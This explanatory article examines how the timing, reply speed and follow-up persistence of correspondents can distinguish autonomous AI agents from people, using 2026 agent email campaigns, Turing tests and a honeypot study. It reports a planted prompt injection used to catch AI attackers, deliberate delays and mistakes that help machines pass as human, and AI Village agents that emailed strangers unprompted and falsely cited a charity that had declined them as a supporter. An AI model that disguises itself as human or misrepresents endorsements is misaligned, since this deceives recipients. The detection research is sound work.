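# Telling autonomous agents from human correspondents by timing and behaviour

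## How an agent's timing comes about, and who might be writing

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Agents now send email, post in forums and fill in web forms, and their prose often reads like a person's. Other evidence comes from behaviour, such as how soon the sender replies, how often it tries again, when it is active, and how it types and scrolls. A timing signal is any feature of when a correspondent acts. Website operators have used such signals against simple bots for many years. Agents are harder to identify this way because their timing depends heavily on how somebody set them up, and because a person is often involved at some stage.

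### The emails of August and September 2026

In late summer 2026, many people received emails from agents they had never heard of. The security technologist Bruce Schneier published two of these emails on September 2 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). One sender signed itself "Tenner" and said it was an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the email, its operator (the person or organisation that starts an agent and is responsible for it) had given it a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for model use, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. The email also said that one of the operator's three rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The other email, from a sender using the name agentatwork.xyz, reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently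 run forums. Of the 477 servers that responded, eight had a form containing an instruction meant for language models. This sender also said it was an AI agent.

Far more emails came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that then look for paid work. The earnings can pay for tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers ranging from a $20 fact-check to descriptions of street-view images. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 of these emails in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Ernie Smith, in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), reported more than a dozen in three days, several within three hours. *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article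 on SecurityLab, noted that iLands displayed over 70,000 active agents on September 16.

Many of the senders disclosed that they were AIs. JayJay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, quotes two sales pitches whose senders volunteered that an AI was writing. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes more than a dozen emails with "AI agent" in the subject line. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email from an agent named Kudzu whose subject line ended with the word "automated". So these recipients rarely had to guess whether a machine had written the text.

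Some of that is a selection effect, though. An agent that writes well and doesn't disclose that it is an agent does not end up in an article about agent email, so we can't tell from these cases what share of agents disclose. Koebler mentions in passing that the newsroom gets even more emails from supposed humans whose text an AI clearly wrote. A label is also only a claim, since a person can type "I am an AI agent" if that looks likelier to get a reply.

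The recipients could not tell who was behind the messages. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a pitch received on September 8 from "Christopher", which identified itself as an AI agent on iLands. The disclosure left open whether a person had decided to make contact, whether anyone had reviewed the draft, and who would take responsibility for the exchange. Kgomo also discusses an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from an agent called Sam Ellis. The email mentioned a human operator who reviews the agent's publication decisions, but this does not show that the operator approved the email to Ord.

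The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, told Sebo that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. An individual owner could still have told an agent to try emailing professors. It is also possible that nobody suggested it, since an agent given a broad goal may have come up with the idea itself. In December 2025, the public experiment AI Village told its agents to do random acts of kindness. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* recounts that one of them decided, without further prompting, to send thank-you notes to programmers. Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, was furious to receive one.

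Timing did not help these recipients much either. On iLands, several emails sent within three hours came from agents with different names and, as far as outsiders can tell, different owners, even though such a burst looks like the work of one machine. The burst reflects the platform and reveals little about any single agent. A reply can be timed from the message it answers, but a cold email has no visible starting point. JayJay posted the comment that attracted both pitches on August 18 and received them thirteen days later, on August 31. The dates don't show whether the agents found the comment that morning or had waited a week before writing.

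### From trigger to sent message

A language model produces text only when other software calls it. This software, the harness, also gives the model tools, carries out its actions and enforces time limits. Nearly everything about an agent's timing comes from the harness and the people around it.

Something first has to wake the agent. With Nylas, a company that sells mailboxes for agents, the mail system can notify the harness when a message arrives, which takes about a second, or the harness can check the mailbox at set intervals. Many harnesses check on a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent to look for work. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents on one's own computer, the heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login, and the owner can restrict it to certain hours of the day. A message that arrives at a random moment waits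 half an interval on average, so 15 minutes at the default setting, and never more than 30 if all goes well. If the heartbeat fires on the half hour, the 14:07 email waits 23 minutes before a model processes it.

An agent's reply can also be delayed by a queue, because the agent has to finish its current job and the harness decides what goes next. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, messages from the user always go ahead of the heartbeat in the Hermes agent. If the agent was busy through several beats, it gets one wake-up instead of a backlog. The timer restarts from each firing, so a late beat delays the ones after it. Running out of budget can cause a much longer delay. According to SuiteOp's *AI Agents FAQs*, a SuiteOp agent that has used up its budget leaves incoming events unprocessed until the owner raises the limit or the limit resets, so from outside it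 looks like a person who is away.

Once the agent is running, it reads by using tools. The model outputs a tool call, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model can process a long email in seconds, while a person would need minutes to read it. The agent may also have to load its own notes. For example, Tally, an AI that operates a small business called Running Unattended in public, works in scheduled sessions a few times a day and keeps only what is in a set of text files from one session to the next.

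Inference, the model's computation of its next output, comes next and usually takes seconds, or longer if the model writes out its reasoning first. The output may be a finished reply, but more often it is a request to use another tool, such as a web search, and the harness starts another round. A simple answer takes one or two rounds. The agents that wrote to JayJay needed many more, because they had found a remark in a thread of more than a thousand comments, read the product's website and tracked down an email address.

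A person may have to approve an agent's message before it goes out. SuiteOp lets an owner choose a setting for each tool that can change something. On "Auto", the agent acts at once, and on "Ask", a person reviews the proposed action first. When approval is required, the sending time depends on when the reviewer is available, so a message drafted at two in the morning may go out at nine.

Sending adds a final delay, normally a few seconds but longer when the receiving server flags the sender as suspicious. Tenner ran its own mail server, and a receiving server refused one of its seven outgoing messages because the address of Tenner's server had no matching hostname on record. The refusal carried a temporary error code, so a standard mail server would try again later. The agentatwork.xyz email went through a relay because most mail providers would not accept mail from the agent's own address.

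Response latency, the time between the arrival of a message and the reply to it, is then a plain sum:

L = W + Q + Σ(mᵢ + tᵢ) + A + D

Here W is the wait for the trigger, Q the time in the queue, mᵢ and tᵢ the times the model and the tool take in round i, A the approval time and D the delivery time. With invented but reasonable figures, the 14:07 email waits 23 minutes for the heartbeat and two in the queue, then takes six rounds of 15 seconds each and half a minute for delivery, so the reply arrives at 14:34. With instant notification and an empty queue, the same model would deliver the same reply at 14:09. If the reply also needed approval from someone in a meeting until 16:00, it would arrive after that.

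The recipient sees only L. A very short L rules out both a half-hour wait and a person reading carefully, but a long L is consistent with almost any explanation.

Heartbeats are also less regular in practice than the word suggests. The clearest examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that many OpenClaw agents joined in early 2026. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a routine in which the agent fetches a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes, checks the feed, and maybe comments or posts. The timer sets when the agent checks the site, and the agent may check many times before it posts. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives the interval as about four hours, and cites a finding that this rhythm did not show up reliably in the posts. Breakdowns make the timing even less regular. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed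 AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in which agents were woken every 20 minutes, which should have produced 504 sessions each. Each agent had about 400, and the researchers had to restart interrupted sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

### Five kinds of sender

People usually ask whether a correspondent is a human or a bot. At least five different arrangements can produce the same email:

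1. A person writes it.
2. A person has an AI draft it, then sends it. The words are the machine's and the timing is the person's.
3. A fixed script sends it, such as an out-of-office reply or a sales sequence that goes out every Tuesday. The timing is mechanical, but no model decides anything.
4. An agent sends it because a person has just told it to get to work. The session starts when the person feels like it and then runs at machine speed.
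5. An agent running alone sends it, after a heartbeat or an incoming message woke it.

A "human or bot" test can't classify most of this list well. Someone who polishes every email with a chatbot will fail a test of the prose, even though their timing is human. The Tuesday script will fail a timing test, although it is not an agent and few people mind it. Both sorts of agent are autonomous in the sense that no one approves each action, but they leave different patterns of activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) relies on this difference. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so when they feel like it or have time.

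The line between an agent acting alone and one acting on a prompt is also blurry. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed OpenClaw agents, the agents seldom used their heartbeats or scheduled jobs to act independently and tended to ask their operators for detailed instructions. Most of the actions that looked autonomous involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. Technical faults may explain part of this, according to the study, and it covered only agents from early 2026. Even so, the same agent can run alone one day and need prompting the next, with no change in its name or address.

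Some rules allow a human to correspond on an agent's behalf. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes an agent called Clips that wanted to enter a philosophy competition for AI-written essays. The organisers accept autonomous agents, but each entry needs a human custodian with a real name and email address, who may handle the submission and any further correspondence. The organisers could therefore receive emails written by a human, at human hours, about an essay that an agent wrote by itself.

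The address won't settle the matter either. Nylas advertises its agent mailboxes as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account" to anyone who deals with them.

### How to score a detector

A detector is a rule or trained classifier that labels a correspondent as human or agent. Suppose that one looks at 1,000 correspondents, of whom 100 are agents. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
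|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of agents that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged correspondents that are agents, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. The false positive rate is the share of humans that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of accusations that are wrong, which in the same table is 45 of 125, or 36%.

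F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here it is 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71, and a perfect detector scores 1. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so flagging everybody does not produce a good F1. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flagged anyone would still classify 900 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 935 for this one.

All of these figures depend on the detector's threshold. Most detectors compute a score for each correspondent and flag those above some threshold, so a lower threshold catches more agents but also wrongly flags more humans. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random agent gets a higher score than a random human, with ties counting half. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and with no ties, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the agent scores higher in 83,700 of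 them. Guessing gives 0.5. A recipient can't infer from a high AUROC what share of the flags in a particular inbox are right, because that also depends on how common agents are there. If agents were rarer, precision would fall even with the same detector.

The table also assumes that someone knows which row each correspondent belongs in. On Moltbook, where every account is supposed to be an agent, *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate agents running alone from agents that people prompt. A mail filter would put both in the top row and have to decide what to do with the Tuesday script, so a score on one of these tasks does not carry over to the other.

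## How quickly a correspondent replies

Judging whether a reply is suspiciously fast requires knowing how fast people reply. The largest study of email reply times, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), analysed 187 million Yahoo Mail emails between about 2 million users. Half of the replies arrived within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most likely reply time was two minutes. The mean was about 19 hours because some replies came extremely late, a pattern that models of bursty human activity try to explain. A reply after two minutes is therefore normal for a person, at least if it is short.

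To study people rather than bots, Kooti and colleagues kept only pairs of users who had each sent the other at least five replies. The 47-minute figure therefore applies to people who already correspond, and strangers may well reply more slowly. It also excludes messages that got no reply. These users answered about a quarter of all the email they received on quiet days, and less than 5% on days when they received around 100 emails.

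Ordinary circumstances can easily double a person's reply time. Replies from phones took a median of 28 minutes and replies from desktop computers 62. Emails with attachments waited 56 minutes for a reply, against 32 for those without. People were considerably slower to answer emails that arrived at night or on weekends. Teenagers had a median of 13 minutes and users over 50 had a median of 47. (The age figures can hardly come from the same calculation as the overall median, since no age group is above it, so the order of the groups is more useful than the numbers.)

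Longer replies also took longer, up to about 200 words, but typing accounts for very little of the delay. Teenagers took 39 minutes to send a 50-word reply and users over 50 took 79, although most people can type 50 words in a minute or two. Most of a person's delay comes before they start writing, and most of an agent's can come before its heartbeat fires, which is a large part of why the two are hard to tell apart.

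### What a whole thread adds

Someone who exchanges several emails with a correspondent can compare several reply times. In the Yahoo data, half of all threads (a first email and the replies to it) lasted 3.5 hours or less, and 22% lasted more than a day. Replies became faster as a thread went on, except for the last one, which was much slower than those before it. The two partners' reply times also became more similar until about the middle of the thread, then grew apart again. Kooti and colleagues measured this by dividing each reply time by that user's own median, splitting the threads into ten equal parts, and comparing the partners in each part.

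An agent on a 30-minute heartbeat should not show this pattern, because each of its replies waits between 0 and 30 minutes however active the thread is. A thread could therefore reveal an agent that a single reply would not, but there is rarely enough data for this. The median thread contained only two emails, which means one reply. Even with four replies, random delays will get steadily shorter one time in 24. The speeding-up is also an average over many threads, so many people won't show it in a given thread.

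A correspondent's own reply history is more useful, but it isn't available for a stranger. Kooti and colleagues tried to predict whether a reply would take up to 15 minutes, up to 164 minutes, or longer, with about a third of replies in each class. Their classifier was right a little over half the time, compared with a third for guessing. It had 83 inputs, and the five most predictive were all earlier reply times of the two people involved. If a colleague who has always taken a day to reply starts answering everything within a minute, something has changed, though the cause may be as ordinary as a new phone.

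The Yahoo data are more than a decade old, and typical replies have probably become faster if people now answer more of their email on phones. Chat is much faster than email, so a 30-second reply is ordinary there even though it would be remarkable in email. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) recorded a median of 26 seconds and a mean of 35 seconds for people to take their turn in a text chat, where messages averaged about eight words. One of the people was sometimes in two chats at once, which may have raised these figures a little.

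### The fastest reply a person could write

Averages don't establish that a person could not have written a particular reply. For that we need a minimum, which is roughly the time to read the message plus the time to type the answer:

T = (words received ÷ reading speed) + (words sent ÷ typing speed)

Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research puts the average reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, with most adults below 300. In a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers, Dhakal and colleagues found an average typing speed of 52 words per minute, with very fast typists at around 120. In the Yahoo data, the most common reply length was five words and the median was 43. For an incoming email of 200 words, these reading and typing speeds give the following minimum times.

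| Length of reply | Average reader and typist | Very fast reader and typist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 56 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 43 words | 1 min 40 s | 1 min 2 s |
| 150 words | 3 min 43 s | 1 min 55 s |

These times make it easier to suspect that a person wrote the reply, because they assume that the person opened the email the moment it arrived and began typing as soon as they finished reading. The typing volunteers were also copying sentences they could see, which is easier than deciding what to write.

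A person cannot read an email and then compose a 150-word reply within 20 seconds. Even without reading the email, they would have to type at 450 words per minute, nearly four times as fast as a very fast typist. Dictation would also be too slow, because speaking 150 words takes about a minute.

But a person may still have sent it, either by skimming the email and pasting in a standard answer or by clicking on a draft that an AI had prepared. An out-of-office script could also have produced it. If the reply deals with specific details of the message, the script and the standard answer become unlikely, but the AI draft remains plausible. So even this extreme case is strong evidence about how the text was produced but weaker evidence about whether an agent was acting on its own.

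The test also needs a reply of some length. "Yes, Thursday works for me" takes a few seconds to type, so a person could read an equally short message and send that reply in under ten seconds. In chat, someone may already be typing when a new message arrives, and their answer to the earlier message then looks like an impossibly quick answer to the later one.

### How fast agents reply

In early 2025, it looked as if reply speed might identify agents quite well. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, used honeypots (decoy servers that look easy to break into) to find out whether any attackers were AI agents. The researchers placed prompt injections (instructions aimed at a language model) in text that an intruder would see, such as the banner shown when connecting. One of these asked the reader to enter the command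 "cat8193" before doing anything else.

An ordinary attack script would ignore the instruction, but a language model or a curious human might follow it, so the researchers used response time to rule out humans. In earlier tests, their own hacking agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type a response.

Without the injected instruction, response speed could not have distinguished AI agents from other bots, because most of the bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, among which Reworr and Volkov identified eight potential agents. In one session, the attacker followed the instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, meeting both criteria for an AI agent. In another, the attacker also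 followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person who had gone along with the request, but they could not exclude a slow AI agent.

That slow session would be even harder to classify now. The 1.7 seconds was the time a model without extended reasoning needed for a short command, and many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 seconds as a realistic wait for the first word from a reasoning model that has a lot of text to process or extra computation to do, and 2 seconds as a practical lower limit for current models. These are experimental settings rather than measurements of particular products, but the longer wait is more than ten times the figure from the honeypot.

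Models that do little reasoning can also be slow if their input is long. The AI chat partner that Wellyanto and colleagues built took about 11 seconds to generate a short message. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model, and each request contained about 31,000 tokens of instructions, personal history and old messages. Searching the archive for relevant messages took another second.

For an agent that uses tools, these delays add up. Six rounds of 20 seconds each take two minutes, while a very fast person could read a 200-word email and type 150 words in 1 minute 55 seconds. So an agent that reasons at length and looks things up may not be faster than every human, even if it starts work immediately. Its speed could still reveal it on an easy question that needs only one round. Faster chips and smaller models shorten the delays, so there is no reason to expect a stable threshold.

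### Why a slow reply is weak evidence

A scheduled wake-up, a queue or an approval step can make an agent reply as slowly as any person, so a slow reply rules out almost no one, whereas a very fast one can rule out a human.

Suppose an agent checks its mail every 30 minutes and takes one minute to write and send a 150-word reply. It can reply faster than our very fast person, who takes 1 minute 55 seconds, only if the message arrives in the last 55 seconds before a check. A message that arrives at a random moment has a 55 in 1,800 chance of this, or about 3%. The other 97% of replies take between about two and 31 minutes, which is normal for a person. If the mail system notified the same agent instantly, every reply would arrive after one minute, which is too fast for a person.

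A rule based on speed would catch one version of this agent every time and the other hardly ever, even if both used the same model and wrote the same text. The rule's recall depends mostly on how operators configure their mailboxes. If more operators switch from heartbeats to instant notification, the rule will catch more agents without any improvement to the rule itself.

A long delay can be weak evidence that a correspondent is human if the recipient knows something about the harness an agent would be using. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat, an empty queue and no approval step should not take three hours to reply, whereas many people do. But a recipient usually has no way of knowing these settings, and an operator can easily add a delay on purpose.

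### How people interpret reply speed

The idea of a deliberate delay is as old as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden witness and must decide whether it is a human or a machine. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* includes a sample dialogue in which the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. An instant answer would expose a machine, and Turing later explains that perfect accuracy would too, so a machine taking the test would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

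Delays also change how people feel about software they know is software. Gnewuch and colleagues found in 2018 that a customer service chatbot seemed more human, and left users more satisfied, when it waited before replying, with longer waits for longer and more complex messages. Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with a modern language model. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and an AI assistant whose answers were held back until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. People in the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. Many participants took the longer delays as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

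So people do draw conclusions from speed. The question for detection is whether these conclusions help them recognise a machine, and the best evidence comes from a series of Turing tests by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. They knew that a language model would be conspicuous if it answered at full speed, so they gave it a delay. In the version that Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used, the delay in seconds was approximately:

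1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The second term simulates typing at about 40 words per minute, and the third simulates reading. Both multipliers varied slightly at random. The thinking time was also random, usually short but occasionally longer. For a 30-character answer to a 60-character question, the first three terms add up to about 12 seconds.

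The researchers removed other timing clues too. A typing animation appeared after two to five seconds, whether the witness was a person or an AI, and even if a human witness had not started typing. Judges assigned to an AI had to wait as long for their game to begin as recent judges had waited for a human partner. After five minutes of conversation, judges decided that GPT-4 was human in 54% of games, compared with 67% for actual humans.

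Some judges cited reply speed to explain their verdicts, and two drew opposite conclusions from slow replies. One was completely certain that a witness was human because it had taken a while to look up Addis Ababa, but the witness was GPT-4. Another was completely certain that a witness was an AI, partly because the responses took a long time, but the witness was a person. Two cases are too few to estimate how often judges make such mistakes, but they show that judges can take the same slowness as evidence for either verdict, depending on what they imagine the witness is doing.

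*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provides more systematic evidence from an earlier public experiment. The researchers classified 709 reasons that judges gave for their verdicts. Judges sometimes cited slow replies as a reason for thinking a witness was human, about equally often for real humans and for AIs. Jones and Bergen took this as a sign that they had calibrated the delay well. It also means that slow replies did not help judges tell humans from AIs. Some reasons were that replies came too fast or too slow, but most concerned the witness's writing style or personality.

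Newer models did even better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges could compare the two witnesses' reply times directly, but they still chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Of the reasons judges gave for their decisions, 23% concerned the dynamics of the interaction, a category in which response timing is only one item.

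*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, compared students who questioned a witness live with students who only read the transcript afterwards. The live judges could see how long each reply took and choose their own questions. They were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the witness was an AI, the gap was somewhat larger, at 60% against 53%. If timing helped the live judges, it did not help them much. But the AI's replies had an artificial delay here too, so we can't conclude that an agent's natural timing would help as little.

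People may also overlook timing when it does contain a clue. Wellyanto and colleagues designed a game in which participants chatted with two players and had to work out which one was their friend. The other was an AI that imitated the friend using ten years of private messages. The software waited at least ten seconds after each message and then displayed the AI's answer at 40 words per minute, so its replies almost always took about 25 seconds. The human median was 26 seconds, but human reply times varied far more and were sometimes much longer.

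When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 participants said they had suspected it, but none mentioned reply times. They had started the game believing that all the players were human, so they had little reason to time anyone. They would also have needed to compare several replies to notice anything odd, because a single wait of 25 seconds is almost exactly a person's typical reply time.

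## Follow-up messages and persistence

A recipient who doesn't answer has no further reply times to measure, but can still see whether the sender writes again, how soon, and how many times. Follow-up cadence is the spacing and number of these messages, and persistence is how long a correspondent keeps pursuing its aim through silence, refusal or failure. Email threads are usually short, so a sender who writes five times without an answer stands out.

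### What another message costs

A person who has had no answer has to decide whether asking again is worth the effort and the embarrassment. They also have other work, and may forget. Roughly, they should send follow-up number n only if

pₙ × V > cₙ

where pₙ is the chance that this message gets a reply, V is what a reply is worth to them, and cₙ is the cost of sending it. Suppose that a reply is worth $50, that the first follow-up has an 8% chance of getting one, and that each later follow-up has half the chance of the one before. (These figures are invented.) If each message costs a person $1.50 in time and embarrassment, they send two and give up, because the third would earn $1.00 on average. A sender who pays two cents per message should send eight.

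Few agents calculate anything like this. An agent has a stored goal and a trigger that starts it running. In AI Village, the public experiment whose agents emailed Rob Pike, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) includes a reminder of the current goal, according to the project's FAQ. If the harness also keeps a list of unanswered emails, the agent sees the same ones each time it runs, and no social awkwardness discourages it from writing again.

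This suggests four patterns to look for, the simplest of which is evenly spaced reminders. *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) describes a chat agent that sends a gentle reminder if the user hasn't answered a question within six hours, and moves on to a new question after 20 hours. A person might also wait six hours, but not every time.

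An agent will probably also put equal effort into every thread, whereas people concentrate on the promising ones. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, which gain a victim's trust over weeks of chat and then push fake investments. To save labour, the human operators drop targets who have little money, keep expressing doubts or reply infrequently.

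A long silence should have little effect on how quickly an agent replies, because the agent can reload its notes. A person who gets an answer after three weeks has to remember what they asked and find time to deal with it.

An agent may continue after a refusal, either because its goal hasn't changed or because the next message is already scheduled. *Proactive AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for agents that start conversations, gives the example of an encouraging message planned for the next morning. If the user shares news that makes the message inappropriate, the agent will still send it unless the system re-examines its plans.

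### Poldrack and the false David Epstein

In October 2026, somebody using the name of the bestselling author David Epstein wrote to Russ Poldrack to praise his book. *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) gives the time of each message, so readers can work out the time between messages.

| Message sent | Sender | Time since the previous message |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, October 6, 6:03 PM | "Epstein" | – |
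| Tuesday, 7:38 PM | Poldrack | 1 h 35 min |
| Wednesday, 12:31 AM | "Epstein" | 4 h 53 min |
| Wednesday, 6:21 AM | Poldrack | 5 h 50 min |
| Wednesday, 2:44 PM | "Epstein" | 8 h 23 min |
| Thursday, 7:32 AM | Poldrack | 16 h 48 min |
| Thursday, 8:12 AM | "Epstein" | 40 min |
| Thursday, 11:40 AM | Poldrack | 3 h 28 min |

Without the names, it would be hard to tell which correspondent was the machine. Poldrack left "Epstein" waiting for almost 17 hours, and his account shows no reminder in that time. An agent with the six-hour rule would have sent one on Wednesday evening. The fastest reply came after the longest silence, as we would expect from an agent that resumes instantly, but 40 minutes is also a normal time for a person. The replies also show no obvious heartbeat. An agent that woke every half hour and always needed about the same time to write would send its replies at the same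 point in each half hour, but these went out 1, 14 and 12 minutes in.

Instead, the text gave the sender away. Epstein's office confirmed that he had not written the emails, and Poldrack asked Claude to look at them. Claude pointed out that every reply had the same structure: flattery, Poldrack's own points repeated back to him one by one, a single open question, and an assurance that a short answer would do. It also said that the sender could be a human using a model to write everything. Poldrack describes the campaign as LLM-driven, but waits of five and eight hours are what one would expect if a person was pasting text between a chatbot and Gmail whenever they had time.

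Other scams of this type do seem to work that way. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026) reproduces an email in which the sender included the chatbot's entire output by mistake. The chatbot had classified the target as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the exchange in Phase 3, and discussed why the reply should not include a payment link yet. Strauss attributes the slip to a human scammer, although a badly built automatic system could make the same mistake. If a person did press Send, that person controlled the timing of a sequence a model had planned.

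The lack of reminders may also be deliberate, since a sender who plans a long exchange has little reason to send one on the second day. Strauss notes that these scams often involve very long exchanges that gradually lead the target towards paying. Goldberg, who confronted a similar impersonator, said that they usually end in a referral to a fake promotion expert.

Some senders continue when they have good reason to stop. In alinaa's *Wrong Author, Wrong Genre*, an apparently automated book marketer keeps pitching after the recipient explains that she did not write the book. Writer Beware's *Army of Bots* (2025) describes a scammer who contacted the blog again a few weeks after it had publicly exposed the scheme, and calls such persistence typical of these businesses. Neither account proves who or what sent the messages.

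### Agents that kept going, but not with the same person

Agents certainly wrote the emails in AI Village. In the week of December 22, 2025, an act of kindness counted towards their goal only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, which gave the agents a strong incentive to chase people who didn't reply. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and 31 on the second, while Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and 12. Most recipients did not answer. The timeline lists no reminders to them. The agents wrote to new people instead, and by Christmas Day their running total had reached 157 acts.

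So the agents persisted with the goal rather than with any particular thread. The mail provider could have noticed this, though a recipient who got one email could not. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) extracted the log of Opus's work on December 25. Its emails to three well-known programmers went out at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43 AM. The log shows that the agent started on each person when it had finished with the last, although the gaps of 14 and 15 minutes look like a timer. The email to Pike took several attempts. Three times the agent's working session ended before the email was ready, and each time the agent started another, when a person might well have given up. The message still went out within six minutes of the first log entry about Pike.

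*What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an earlier campaign in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity must have "read and reviewed our tool", and the agents began to cite Heifer as a supporter in emails to other organisations. Tekofsky reports no further attempts to persuade Heifer itself.

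The model also made a large difference. In the same environment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each, and o3 sent none. Predictions based on the Claude agents would have greatly overestimated how persistent these three models were.

The December emails stopped when the operator intervened. On December 26, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and his team added this to their prompt. Two recipients had complained by then, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who replied only "Stop." It isn't clear that the complaints alone would have stopped the emails. AI Digest's timeline, which a language model summarised, says the agents discovered the complaints at 18:10 on December 25, but that was apparently before the email to van Rossum was sent. The timeline also includes an agent's remark that the complaints validated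 "Adam's new policy", which suggests that the agents read them only after Binksmith intervened.

Agents can also fail to persist for reasons other than tact. According to AI Village's FAQ, its agents often don't bother to read incoming email. They keep long-term information in notes that they periodically rewrite, and an agent may drop something important, such as the fact that it has a Twitter account, and never tweet again. An agent's ability to resume a thread instantly after three weeks therefore depends on whether the thread is still in its notes and whether it checks its inbox.

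### People with schedules, agents with limits

Sales and publicity teams have long used software that sends a second and third message after a set number of days. In July 2026, a publicist named June Barton offered a journalist an interview with the founder of a wellness app and wrote again when the journalist did not reply. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that Barton did not exist. Barton's photo was AI-generated, and the email address led to Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. The firm later admitted using fake publicists without telling its clients, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026). Neither account establishes that an agent sent the follow-up, since people at the firm could just as easily have sent it with a mailing tool.

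MediaPost's *Counterfeit People Are Already In Your Inbox* (2026) opens with the emails that arrive every morning from a Joe, a Sally or a Fred who is "checking in" or "following up". These could come from agents or from scheduled sequences. The two look alike because an extra message costs a sales team almost nothing once it has set up a sequence, so the team has the same reason to send eight follow-ups as an agent does. Evenly spaced reminders are good evidence of a timer, but they don't show that a language model wrote the messages.

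Replying to a reminder could help distinguish an agent from a fixed sequence of automated messages. A fixed sequence either stops after a reply or continues regardless of it, while an agent can answer a specific question and then return to its request. However, a salesperson who takes over when someone replies can do the same, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

Low persistence within a thread is weak evidence that a correspondent is human. Waugh reports that three linked publicity agencies sent British journalists hundreds of emails that seemed to be AI-written. The agencies kept changing addresses to avoid blocks, yet frequently ignored journalists who replied with questions. A journalist judging by one of those threads could have missed how persistent the campaign was.

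Judging by scammers, returning after a long silence does not distinguish agents from humans either. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system in which a language model plays the victim to keep scammers talking. Across 1,285 exchanges, 52.1% were still active after one day and 13.5% after a week, and one scammer left a gap of 126.8 days. Some of these scammers may have used automation themselves, so the figures describe scam operations rather than people in general.

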